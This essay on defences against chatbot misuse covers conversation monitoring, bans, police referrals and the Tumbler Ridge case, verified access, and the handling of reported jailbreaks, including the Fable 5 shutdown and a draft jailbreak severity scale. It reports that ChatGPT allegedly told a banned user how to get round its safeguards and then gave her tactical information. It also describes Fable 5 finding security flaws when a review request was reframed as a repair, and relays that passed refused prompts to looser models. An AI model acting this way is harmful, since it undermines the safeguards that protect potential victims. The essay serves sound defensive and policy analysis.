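An email scanner can inspect the attachment to a fraudulent email, and a blocklist can stop the victim from opening the web page it links to. Both work equally well whether a person or a chatbot wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most defences should be placed where attackers use a model's output, because the model often lacks information about what its answer is for. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani called society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

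Narayanan and Kapoor see one safety advantage in closed models, that the developer can review how people have used them. They consider such review far easier than building safety into the model. An account may contain hundreds of requests, so a reviewer has much more to go on than a model judging a single request. The reviewer can also take longer, and may be able to compare the account with an attack that has already happened. But in 2024 they found little reliable evidence on how well such monitoring worked, because developers published so little about it.

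### Locks and alarms

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that detection matters more than prevention for truly dangerous uses. He cites a former colleague who used to say that an alarm protects a house from burglars better than a lock does. Someone serious about building a weapon will look elsewhere for the information if a chatbot refuses, so it is better to find that person than merely to turn them away.

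Barak adds that detection reverses the odds. An attacker who wants an answer has to get past a refusal only once, but an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to escape notice with every request. If monitoring has a chance d of noticing each request, and the chances are independent, then:

chance of going unnoticed in n requests = (1 − d)ⁿ

If d, the chance of detecting each request, is only 2%, an attacker who makes one request has a 98% chance of going unnoticed. That chance falls to 36% after 50 requests and to less than 2% after 200. The attacker's true odds are better, because a disguise that gets past the monitor once may get past it every time.

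Barak also thinks a developer can set a lower threshold for flagging a request than for blocking it, since a flag doesn't make the chatbot less useful and only takes resources to investigate. Investigating can be expensive, though. In the invented example of a chatbot with 10 billion requests a year, a classifier that wrongly picked out 0.1% of them would block 10 million harmless requests, at a cost of $1 each in wasted time. If people reviewed those requests instead, at five minutes each and $50 an hour, the reviews would cost about $42 million, roughly four times as much as blocking. Review would cost less than blocking only if a second automated check dismissed most of the flags. If it dismissed 95%, the reviews would cost about $2 million.

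There are two good replies to Barak. One is that some harm, such as a sexual image of a classmate, is done the first time a jailbreak works, and banning the user the next day doesn't undo it. The other is that developers can't monitor copies of open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that anyone who hosts a model for others, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. That would cover many users of open-weight models, but not someone who runs a copy on their own computer.

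It is therefore better to spend money on detection than on more resistance when an attacker needs many requests and the harm comes well after the first useful answer, as with most serious hacking and probably with biological weapons. More resistance is the better use of money for sexual images, while neither is worth much money for insults.

Resistance and detection also support each other. A chatbot that takes seven hours to jailbreak produces a long record of failed attempts, which gives the developer more to notice than a chatbot that gives in at once.

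### Reviewing conversations

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company reviews conversations for signs of violence. Automated systems flag a conversation or an account. Trained staff then read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it, and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user, or pass the case on for deeper investigation.

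This kind of review can catch misuse that no single message reveals. Anthropic's own monitoring uncovered the 2025 espionage campaign, and the company stored business customers' conversations for 30 days partly to find attacks spread over many requests. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes a case from the company's September 2026 report on misuse, in which a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals and spreads through the air. Such research can help scientists recognise a natural strain that might cause a pandemic, but it could also help someone create one.

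The researcher's intent remained unclear even after thousands of messages. Anthropic described five biological cases in the report, all involving working scientists. It banned the accounts but said it could not "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Some of these scientists may have lost access to Claude for doing legitimate research.

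Review is likely to miss a user who needs only one or two answers, or whose requests look like everyone else's. It also means strangers read some private conversations, and most of those conversations are innocent if attackers are rare. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and worst thoughts. Barak accepts that monitoring conflicts with privacy and warns that governments could use AI systems to watch and control people.

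### Banning accounts

A ban works best against someone who has something to lose and little patience. A teenager who needs another phone number to open a new account may not bother. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a milder measure. ChatGPT can end a conversation that shows a fixation on violence or an intention to cause serious harm, and if this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*.

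Bans do much less against an organised user. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. The request came through an intermediary platform that got round Anthropic's regional restrictions and passed any prompt Claude rejected to more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. Singh reports that the operator later regained access under new identities.

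This operator had a substitute ready before Claude refused anything, so neither the refusal nor the ban can have hindered him much. But Anthropic learned how the platform worked, and it shared findings from its investigations with governments and other AI companies where it thought this appropriate. If other companies act on these findings, an attacker may lose access to several services at once.

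To recognise a banned user who comes back, a developer has to keep information that identifies him. The more reliable the identification is, the less anonymous everyone else can be. For example, a company that checks identity documents to keep out a few banned people has to check everyone's.

### Telling the police

OpenAI says it notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian report based on one in the German newspaper Bild, describes a case where this seems to have worked. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT in detail that he intended to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's systems flagged the messages, an employee read them, and the company told the FBI, which alerted investigators in Florida. A court sentenced the man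 to eight years' probation, banned him from contacting the woman or owning a gun, and ordered him to wear an electronic tag for two years.

In this account, the man gave himself away by confiding in the chatbot, not by jailbreaking it. Better jailbreak resistance wouldn't have protected the woman, and police referrals won't catch a careful attacker who never mentions his plans.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline. We can't tell whether referrals had risen, or how many led the police to a real threat. By comparison, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of the year.

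Wrongly referring a user to the police can do serious harm. In February 2026 OpenAI defended its caution about referrals by saying that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that referrals raise privacy concerns, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). Suppose that 100 of a billion users are planning to kill someone, and that monitoring flags 90 of them along with one in 10,000 of everyone else, or about 100,000 innocent people. If reviewers kept all 90 real flags and dismissed 99% of the mistaken ones, they would still refer about 1,000 innocent people to the police.

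In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) objects that lower thresholds would encourage companies to watch their users more closely. He doubts that the duty would stop at chatbots, because technology companies also handle people's emails, text messages and stored documents. He would rather make companies publish their standards for reporting users and how many reports they make each year. If the published standards proved too strict, the government could set common ones.

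### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,700 in British Columbia. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports that she killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then went to a nearby school and killed a teaching assistant, five children aged 12 or 13, and herself.

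Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account, and staff reviewed it. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026). They decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account. Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, writing that OpenAI had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold required.

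After the ban, she opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after her name became public. In September 2026, the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were her conversations with ChatGPT. CityNews' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) summarises the article, which says that OpenAI closed the first account after she asked about mass killings with a real shopping mall as the target. On the second account, ChatGPT allegedly told her how to get round its safeguards and then gave her tactical information. Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes a separate media report alleging that ChatGPT also advised her on 3D-printed weapon accessories. Mother Jones did not disclose its sources, and OpenAI had not answered requests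 for comment when CityNews published its summary.

If the Mother Jones account is right, the ban may have made matters worse, because Van Rootselaar learned from it that she had been noticed, and OpenAI lost track of her while she continued elsewhere in the same product. A developer that bans someone for planning violence should assume that person will return, and decide when it issues the ban whether anyone else needs to know.

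OpenAI had also changed its referral rules before O'Leary wrote her letter. Over the previous several months it had brought in experts on mental health and behaviour, and it no longer expected a user to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack before it would make a referral. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account under the new rules. If the rules changed before the shooting, reviewing old cases might have brought this one to the police in time. In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). A developer should reassess its flagged messages without being asked whenever it lowers its referral threshold.

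We don't know that a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police had already dealt with Van Rootselaar over her mental health. The gaming company Roblox had also banned her over a game that simulated a shooting spree, and she had posted elsewhere about mass shooters. The police might have added OpenAI's warning to a file and done nothing, but they were better placed than either company to put these signs together.

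OpenAI promised to set up a direct contact with the Canadian police, get better at finding banned users who return, and periodically review how readily its systems flag possible violence. meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026) reports that by April the company had given Canada's AI safety institute access to its protocols. British Columbia sued the company in September.

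Since the October changes, teenagers can no longer get practical information from ChatGPT about weapons and security systems that could help someone commit violence, even when they show no sign of violent intent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. ChatGPT also gives all users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. These limits will frustrate some students and journalists, and they don't address the decision that went wrong in June 2025, when OpenAI already had the information. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, similarly points out that proposals to restrict access to chatbots wouldn't specify what a company must do once it detects alarming behaviour. OpenAI's promised safety reports, due every six months from early 2027, may help more if they show how often referrals turn out to be right.

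### Letting verified professionals in

When a classifier blocks a vaccine researcher, the developer can correct the mistake by checking who she is. In an example from Barak, 90% of the people who ask a biology question have good reasons and 10% have bad ones, and an employer or a professional record might show which group a user belongs to.

Anthropic runs several programmes of this kind. Under Project Glasswing, selected organisations use its most capable models to secure their software. The Cyber Verification Program gives people who do defensive security work access to certain models with looser hacking safeguards. The Life Sciences Verification Program lets approved scientists use Claude Mythos 5.1 for professional research. Anthropic says this model differs from Fable 5.1 only in its safeguards, and that each scientist gets looser safeguards only for their own field. OpenAI's *Preparedness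 Framework* likewise allows the company to release a dangerous capability if only trustworthy people can use it.

Verified access makes strict safeguards for the public easier to defend, because professionals blocked by those safeguards have another way to get access. Few had that option at first. In September 2026, Anthropic had enrolled only its first life scientists, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Access can also depend on a government, even though a hospital security team in Ghana may need the model as much as one in Boston. DIGIT reported that after the US order in June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations once officials had approved it, while other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, were still waiting.

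Checking someone's profession doesn't reveal what they intend to do. All five of Anthropic's biological cases involved working scientists, and some might well have passed a check of their qualifications. Someone can also steal an approved user's login. Verified accounts therefore need closer monitoring than ordinary ones, because a jailbreak or theft of a verified account exposes more.

Applicants give up some privacy, since they have to disclose who they are and probably what they are working on. But they choose to apply, and nobody else has to identify themselves. That is fairer than demanding identity documents from every user to serve a few thousand specialists.

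### Defences that work whichever model the attacker used

None of these measures stops someone who runs an open-weight model at home. But he still has to act on its answers, and other people may be able to stop him then.

A person who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who is buying. A chatbot can advise someone on what to order but can't make the DNA. Screening takes away little privacy, since the supplier has to know the sequence to make the DNA. It misses people who find a supplier that doesn't screen, and it may do little about scientists who already have dangerous material in their laboratories.

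The equivalent for hacking is to repair the software. Repairing a flaw stops every attacker from using it, whether they use Claude, an open-weight model or no AI. But Barak notes that better ways of finding flaws would be useless without a system for sending out updates whose origin a computer can verify. Even then, people are slow to change. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking whether a file has changed, in 1996. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems were still using it in 2020.

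These defences also shift the burden of misuse onto people who may never have used a chatbot. A hospital has to pay for its own updates, and everyone has to learn that a realistic photograph may be fake. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI developers have a moral duty to bear some of this burden, because they profit from the beneficial uses, but see no legal way to make developers do so. A developer can help voluntarily by giving defenders early access to its best models, as Anthropic does through Glasswing. But until the repairs are in place, a developer has no good reason to relax its resistance to jailbreaks for hacking.

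## Responding when a jailbreak is reported

Developers find some jailbreaks through their own monitoring and learn of others from people who report them, usually without having harmed anyone. The developer then has to judge how serious a reported jailbreak is, often before it knows whether attackers have it too. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one was. A single team's report led to the withdrawal of a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

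### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the planned release several times and that the government hadn't objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

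Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then got Fable 5 to provide hacking help that its safeguards should have blocked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading developers' models. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

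Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a national security threat, with no further details. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

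On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. It had also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks.

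### What the Amazon researchers found

Most of what the public knows about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to read it. Moussouris co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

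According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers gave three Claude models open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it, which meant finding the flaws. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that test the repairs, which took several manual steps. Moussouris regards this as ordinary defensive work and denies that it was a bypass.

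An attacker could use the same list of flaws. Anthropic also reports that in one case Fable 5 produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which Moussouris doesn't mention. Anthropic and Moussouris may be describing the same thing, since a script that tests a repair often has to try the attack that the repair should stop. But this later account is somewhat less reassuring than Anthropic's first, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which described only the discovery of a few minor flaws that were already known.

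Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker practically no extra capability.

Anthropic is the only source for these comparisons, but other experts found them believable. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, had spoken to technical staff on the different sides and said the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes an open letter in which dozens of security professionals made a similar argument. Moussouris signed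 it, but acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report. The letter is therefore good evidence of what other models can do in general, but much weaker evidence about this finding.

### The government's case

The order didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology with intelligence uses, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The government's concern therefore has to be inferred from what officials and advisers said.

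In the fullest account, David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak of the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the jailbreak wasn't serious, but Sacks thought any bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon must be serious. Another official told Axios that other companies' models were less of a threat because they weren't as capable as Mythos.

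This argument is stronger than the open letter suggests. Anthropic itself had said that models like Mythos were too dangerous to release to the public, so Fable 5's safeguards mattered a great deal. Three days after the launch, nobody could be sure what else the technique could do. A method that finds a minor flaw today might find a serious one after a week of refinement, so pausing for a few days to check could have been reasonable even though the first results were harmless.

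The argument doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users already had the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block. The government seems to have had other worries about Mythos 5. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved for access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. So the jailbreak may have triggered the order without being the only reason for it.

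The news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group of using the jailbreak. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House never raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak.

Some critics suspected a political motive, because the administration had already clashed with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection. Senator Mark Warner, who thinks export restrictions on advanced AI may sometimes be warranted, questioned whether this one was about national security at all. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", since the powers it relied on weren't designed for AI systems that the public uses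 online.

### No jailbreaks, or no severe jailbreaks

During the talks, officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Under that standard, any jailbreak is a reason to withdraw a model. Fable 5 fails it, as does every other chatbot. There is also a theoretical reason to think that no chatbot can meet the standard. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible prompt. The proof doesn't show that anyone will find such a prompt easily, so it gives no reason to stop making jailbreaks harder.

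A "no jailbreaks" standard also discourages people from looking for them. A developer that invites outsiders to test its model will look less safe than one that doesn't, because it will collect more reports. Ben Murphy, of the Institute for Progress, warned that the order could make developers less open with the government about future models. A developer that fears being shut down over any jailbreak also has good reason to block many more requests that are harmless.

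The alternative, "no severe jailbreaks", depends on what an attacker gains. It fits the expected-harm calculation better because a jailbreak that gives attackers no added capability adds no harm, however many people use it. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, Amazon's finding was no reason to withdraw Fable 5.

But if they are right, there was also little reason to block the technique. Anthropic says the new classifier stops it in over 99% of cases but produces more false positives for programmers. Moussouris had warned that any attempt to fix the behaviour would only make the model worse for defence. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that this happened, and that it matters most for organisations that need AI's help but will never qualify for Mythos.

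In its announcement, Anthropic said that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's report of their opinion, and Anthropic did not say that they had verified the 99% figure, though some coverage, including Resilient Cyber's, credits CAISI with doing so. In any case, blocking 99% of something that Haiku 4.5 will do for anyone prevents very little harm. The new classifier made more sense as a way to get Fable 5 back than as a safety measure.

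"No severe jailbreaks" is also useless as a standard until someone defines "severe". In June the two sides had no agreed definition and argued about the word over the phone as a deadline approached. A few days later they were drafting a framework to assess severity and guide government intervention, according to Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026).

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

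In early July Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which software companies use to rate flaws from 0 to 10. The CJS scale scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
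| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools or models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even an expert, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target and attack it works for | It works on a single flaw | It works on many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with chatbots it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
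| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The scorer adds up the four scores, and the total sets one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Anthropic's examples include a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many hacking tasks (CJS-4) and getting a chatbot to reproduce a harmless example from common tutorials (CJS-0).

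If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, it is rated CJS-0 and the other three axes are not scored. Without this rule, a famous trick that works every time but yields only textbook material would get severe scores on those axes and look dangerous.

The rule has no effect when the gain is small but not zero. Because the scores are added, a well-known jailbreak with a slight gain could end up at the same level as an obscure one with a large gain. The expected-harm formula multiplies its terms, so a tiny gain keeps the total small unless the damage or the number of attackers is enormous. Multiplying the scores would probably reflect the risk better, but the result would be harder to work out during an emergency.

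The total also sets a minimum level, which a scorer may raise but never lower. A scorer might raise it because the jailbreak has revealed a dangerous new flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Other reasons are that no fix will be available soon or that the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. The minimum makes it harder for a developer to explain away an embarrassing result, but the developer can still choose low scores on the four axes.

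### The same answer in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, which many Java programs use to record their activity. Researchers discovered the flaw in December 2021, and it received the maximum CVSS score of 10 (Beraud, 2024).

Suppose a jailbreak had led a chatbot to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool or model could. The capability gain would have been very high, because the attacker would have had a way into a vast number of systems whose owners didn't know they were exposed. But a technique that could find only this one flaw would score zero for breadth, so the total might understate the danger. The scorer could then raise the level, because a new critical flaw in widely deployed software is one of the listed reasons to raise it.

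Now suppose someone uses the same kind of jailbreak to find Log4Shell today. The chatbot gives the same answer, but every scanner already detects the flaw. The capability gain is zero, so scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

A severity level therefore needs a date, because open-weight models catch up within months and a jailbreak that scores high in July could score close to zero the following February. A developer should regrade its unfixed jailbreaks when a strong open-weight model comes out. This doesn't break the rule against lowering a score, because it is a new assessment against a new baseline.

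Amazon's finding would also be a CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparisons are right, because the grade depends almost entirely on how the model compares with others. The technique's ease of use and the newspaper coverage of it wouldn't matter. But if Fable 5 had done even slightly better than the alternatives, both would have counted against it, and the level could have risen sharply.

The choice of models to compare with also matters. Suppose two closed chatbots can both be jailbroken to write the same dangerous program, and nothing else can write it. Each developer could grade its own jailbreak as zero, because attackers could get the program from the other chatbot. Both could then leave their jailbreaks unfixed, and attackers could go on using them. A better baseline would include only what attackers would still have if every developer fixed its own product, mainly published tools and open-weight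 models. For the Amazon report, an open-weight model that found the same flaws would be stronger evidence than GPT-5.5, because OpenAI can start blocking such requests but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model.

### Who decides how severe a jailbreak is

In practice, developers grade reports about their own models. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that this gives developers a reason to understate severity, since they like to boast that their models have withstood outside testing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies before release. In his experience, developers listen but dispute a finding's severity, set their own timetable for fixing it, and don't promise to act. As testers, he and Barton-Cooper have an interest in their findings being taken seriously, but they are also among the few people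 who know how developers respond.

A government has the opposite incentive. People may blame an official who leaves a chatbot online if attackers then use it to rob a bank, but few will blame him for the hours programmers lose to an unnecessary block. So neither the developer nor the government is an ideal judge. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert, and publishing how often a developer's leaders overrule that expert. Resilient Cyber would give an established standards group control of the scale, for the same reason that software companies shouldn't own the system that scores the flaws in their products.

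The CJS scale covers only hacking, and it wouldn't transfer well to every other harm a chatbot might cause. For example, tools for making sexual images of real people already exist, so a scorer might put the capability gain from a jailbreak that produces them at zero and stop there, even though the person pictured would still be harmed. The scale's comparison with existing tools also misses the uplift to some users who wouldn't seek out a special tool but will use a chatbot they already have open.

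0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, an older scoring system that covers more subjects, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 on how many models and companies they affect, how many subjects they work for, and how dangerous the output is. One of its tests checks for instructions on weaponising anthrax. But it doesn't consider what an attacker could already get elsewhere, which is the most useful part of Anthropic's draft.

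Resilient Cyber's main criticism is that the four axes don't account for where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more serious in an AI agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. Software security had a similar problem with CVSS. For years, US federal agencies set repair deadlines mainly by CVSS score, although research suggested that going by severity alone was no better than choosing flaws at random. They now also consider factors such as whether attackers are exploiting a flaw. A company that uses someone else's model should treat the developer's CJS level as a starting point and assess what a jailbroken version could reach on the company's systems.

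The four axes have spread beyond Anthropic to the Frontier Model Forum's framework. That should make it easier for developers to compare findings, but the Forum is an industry body, so the objection that developers are grading themselves still applies.

It is less clear what would lead the US government to intervene again. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that by early August the White House had reviewed a framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but refused to publish it. Small developers outside the meeting therefore couldn't read rules that might one day apply to them. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, argued that a civilian agency should oversee advanced AI so that people could see and question its decisions.

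### Handling a report

A developer that receives a report can take five steps.

1. Reproduce the result. The developer should try the technique many times with all the usual safeguards on, and on related tasks, to find out whether it is reliable and how far it extends. It should also search its records for anyone else who has used it.
2. Compare it with other models and tools. The developer gives them the same tasks, including at least one open-weight model. It is worth preparing this test in advance, because there may be only hours to run it, and asking an outsider to repeat it.
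3. Grade it. If the capability gain is zero, the developer can record the finding and stop. Otherwise it scores the other axes and considers whether the way the model is used makes the jailbreak worse.
4. Patch it, if the harm prevented justifies the cost. The developer should count how many harmless requests the patch blocks before releasing it. For a severe jailbreak, it can start with a crude block and refine it later.
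5. Tell others. The person who sent the report should learn the grade and the reasons for it. Other developers need to know if the technique works on their models, as does the government if the jailbreak is severe. The public can usually wait until there is a fix.

Anthropic has committed to parts of this. It was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks.

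In June, Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and checked some of the flaws against other models by the evening of the shutdown, but it didn't convince the government. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. That is easy to say afterwards, and nobody trains a good classifier in 90 minutes, but Amazon had told Anthropic about the problem before it told the White House. A crude block, announced as temporary, would have annoyed programmers for a few days, which is much better than losing the model for nearly three weeks.

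### Where someone can report a jailbreak

These steps can begin only if the report reaches someone who can act on it. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that most leading developers had no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks.

| Developer | How an outsider could report a jailbreak in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hacking, for Fable 5: an open programme, unpaid, with no secrecy agreement. Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons: a bounty programme that requires acceptance and a secrecy agreement |
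| OpenAI | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons: a bounty programme that requires acceptance and a secrecy agreement |
| Google DeepMind | Excluded from its programme for security flaws; users can rate an answer as unsafe or fill in a legal form |
| xAI | Excluded from its bounty programme; an email address for safety reports |
| Meta | Excluded from any programme for security flaws |

Anthropic's hacking programme opened after the Fable 5 shutdown and runs on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Participants may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why there is an open channel for reporting hacking jailbreaks but not for those involving weapons of mass destruction. That is plausible, though a working jailbreak for biological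 weapons would also be more dangerous to publish.

A reporting address doesn't guarantee a reply. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given clear guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. Google has argued that programmes of this kind don't suit jailbreaks, which take long-term work across several disciplines to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic trained its new classifier in under three weeks, which supports their argument at least for a narrow technique.

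Another reason for developers not to answer is that a written record of the warning could later help a victim prove negligence in court. This worry is plausible, since OpenAI already faces dozens of lawsuits over its chatbot. People who find jailbreaks also take a legal risk, because testing for harmful output breaks most developers' rules, and promises not to pursue good-faith researchers may not cover it.

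Secrecy agreements are useful because a working jailbreak published online before it is fixed helps attackers. But both bounty programmes forbid participants to discuss their findings without permission, and Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. A researcher who finds that a technique works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the others. Some researchers prefer to post their jailbreaks on X, where anyone can copy them.

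Barton-Cooper and Gleave would allow researchers to publish a general description of a jailbreak once it is fixed or a set period has passed, and to tell governments and other affected developers straight away. In the longer term they want an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company at once, and publish how long each took to respond. CERT/CC, a coordination centre in the United States, has done something similar for software since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, though it will work only if developers respond. A clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many models, so it would need excellent security.

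A company that runs a chatbot on someone else's model can handle jailbreak reports without a bounty programme. It can publish a contact address that a member of staff checks, promise not to ban or sue people who report problems in good faith, and find out in advance whom to contact at its supplier.
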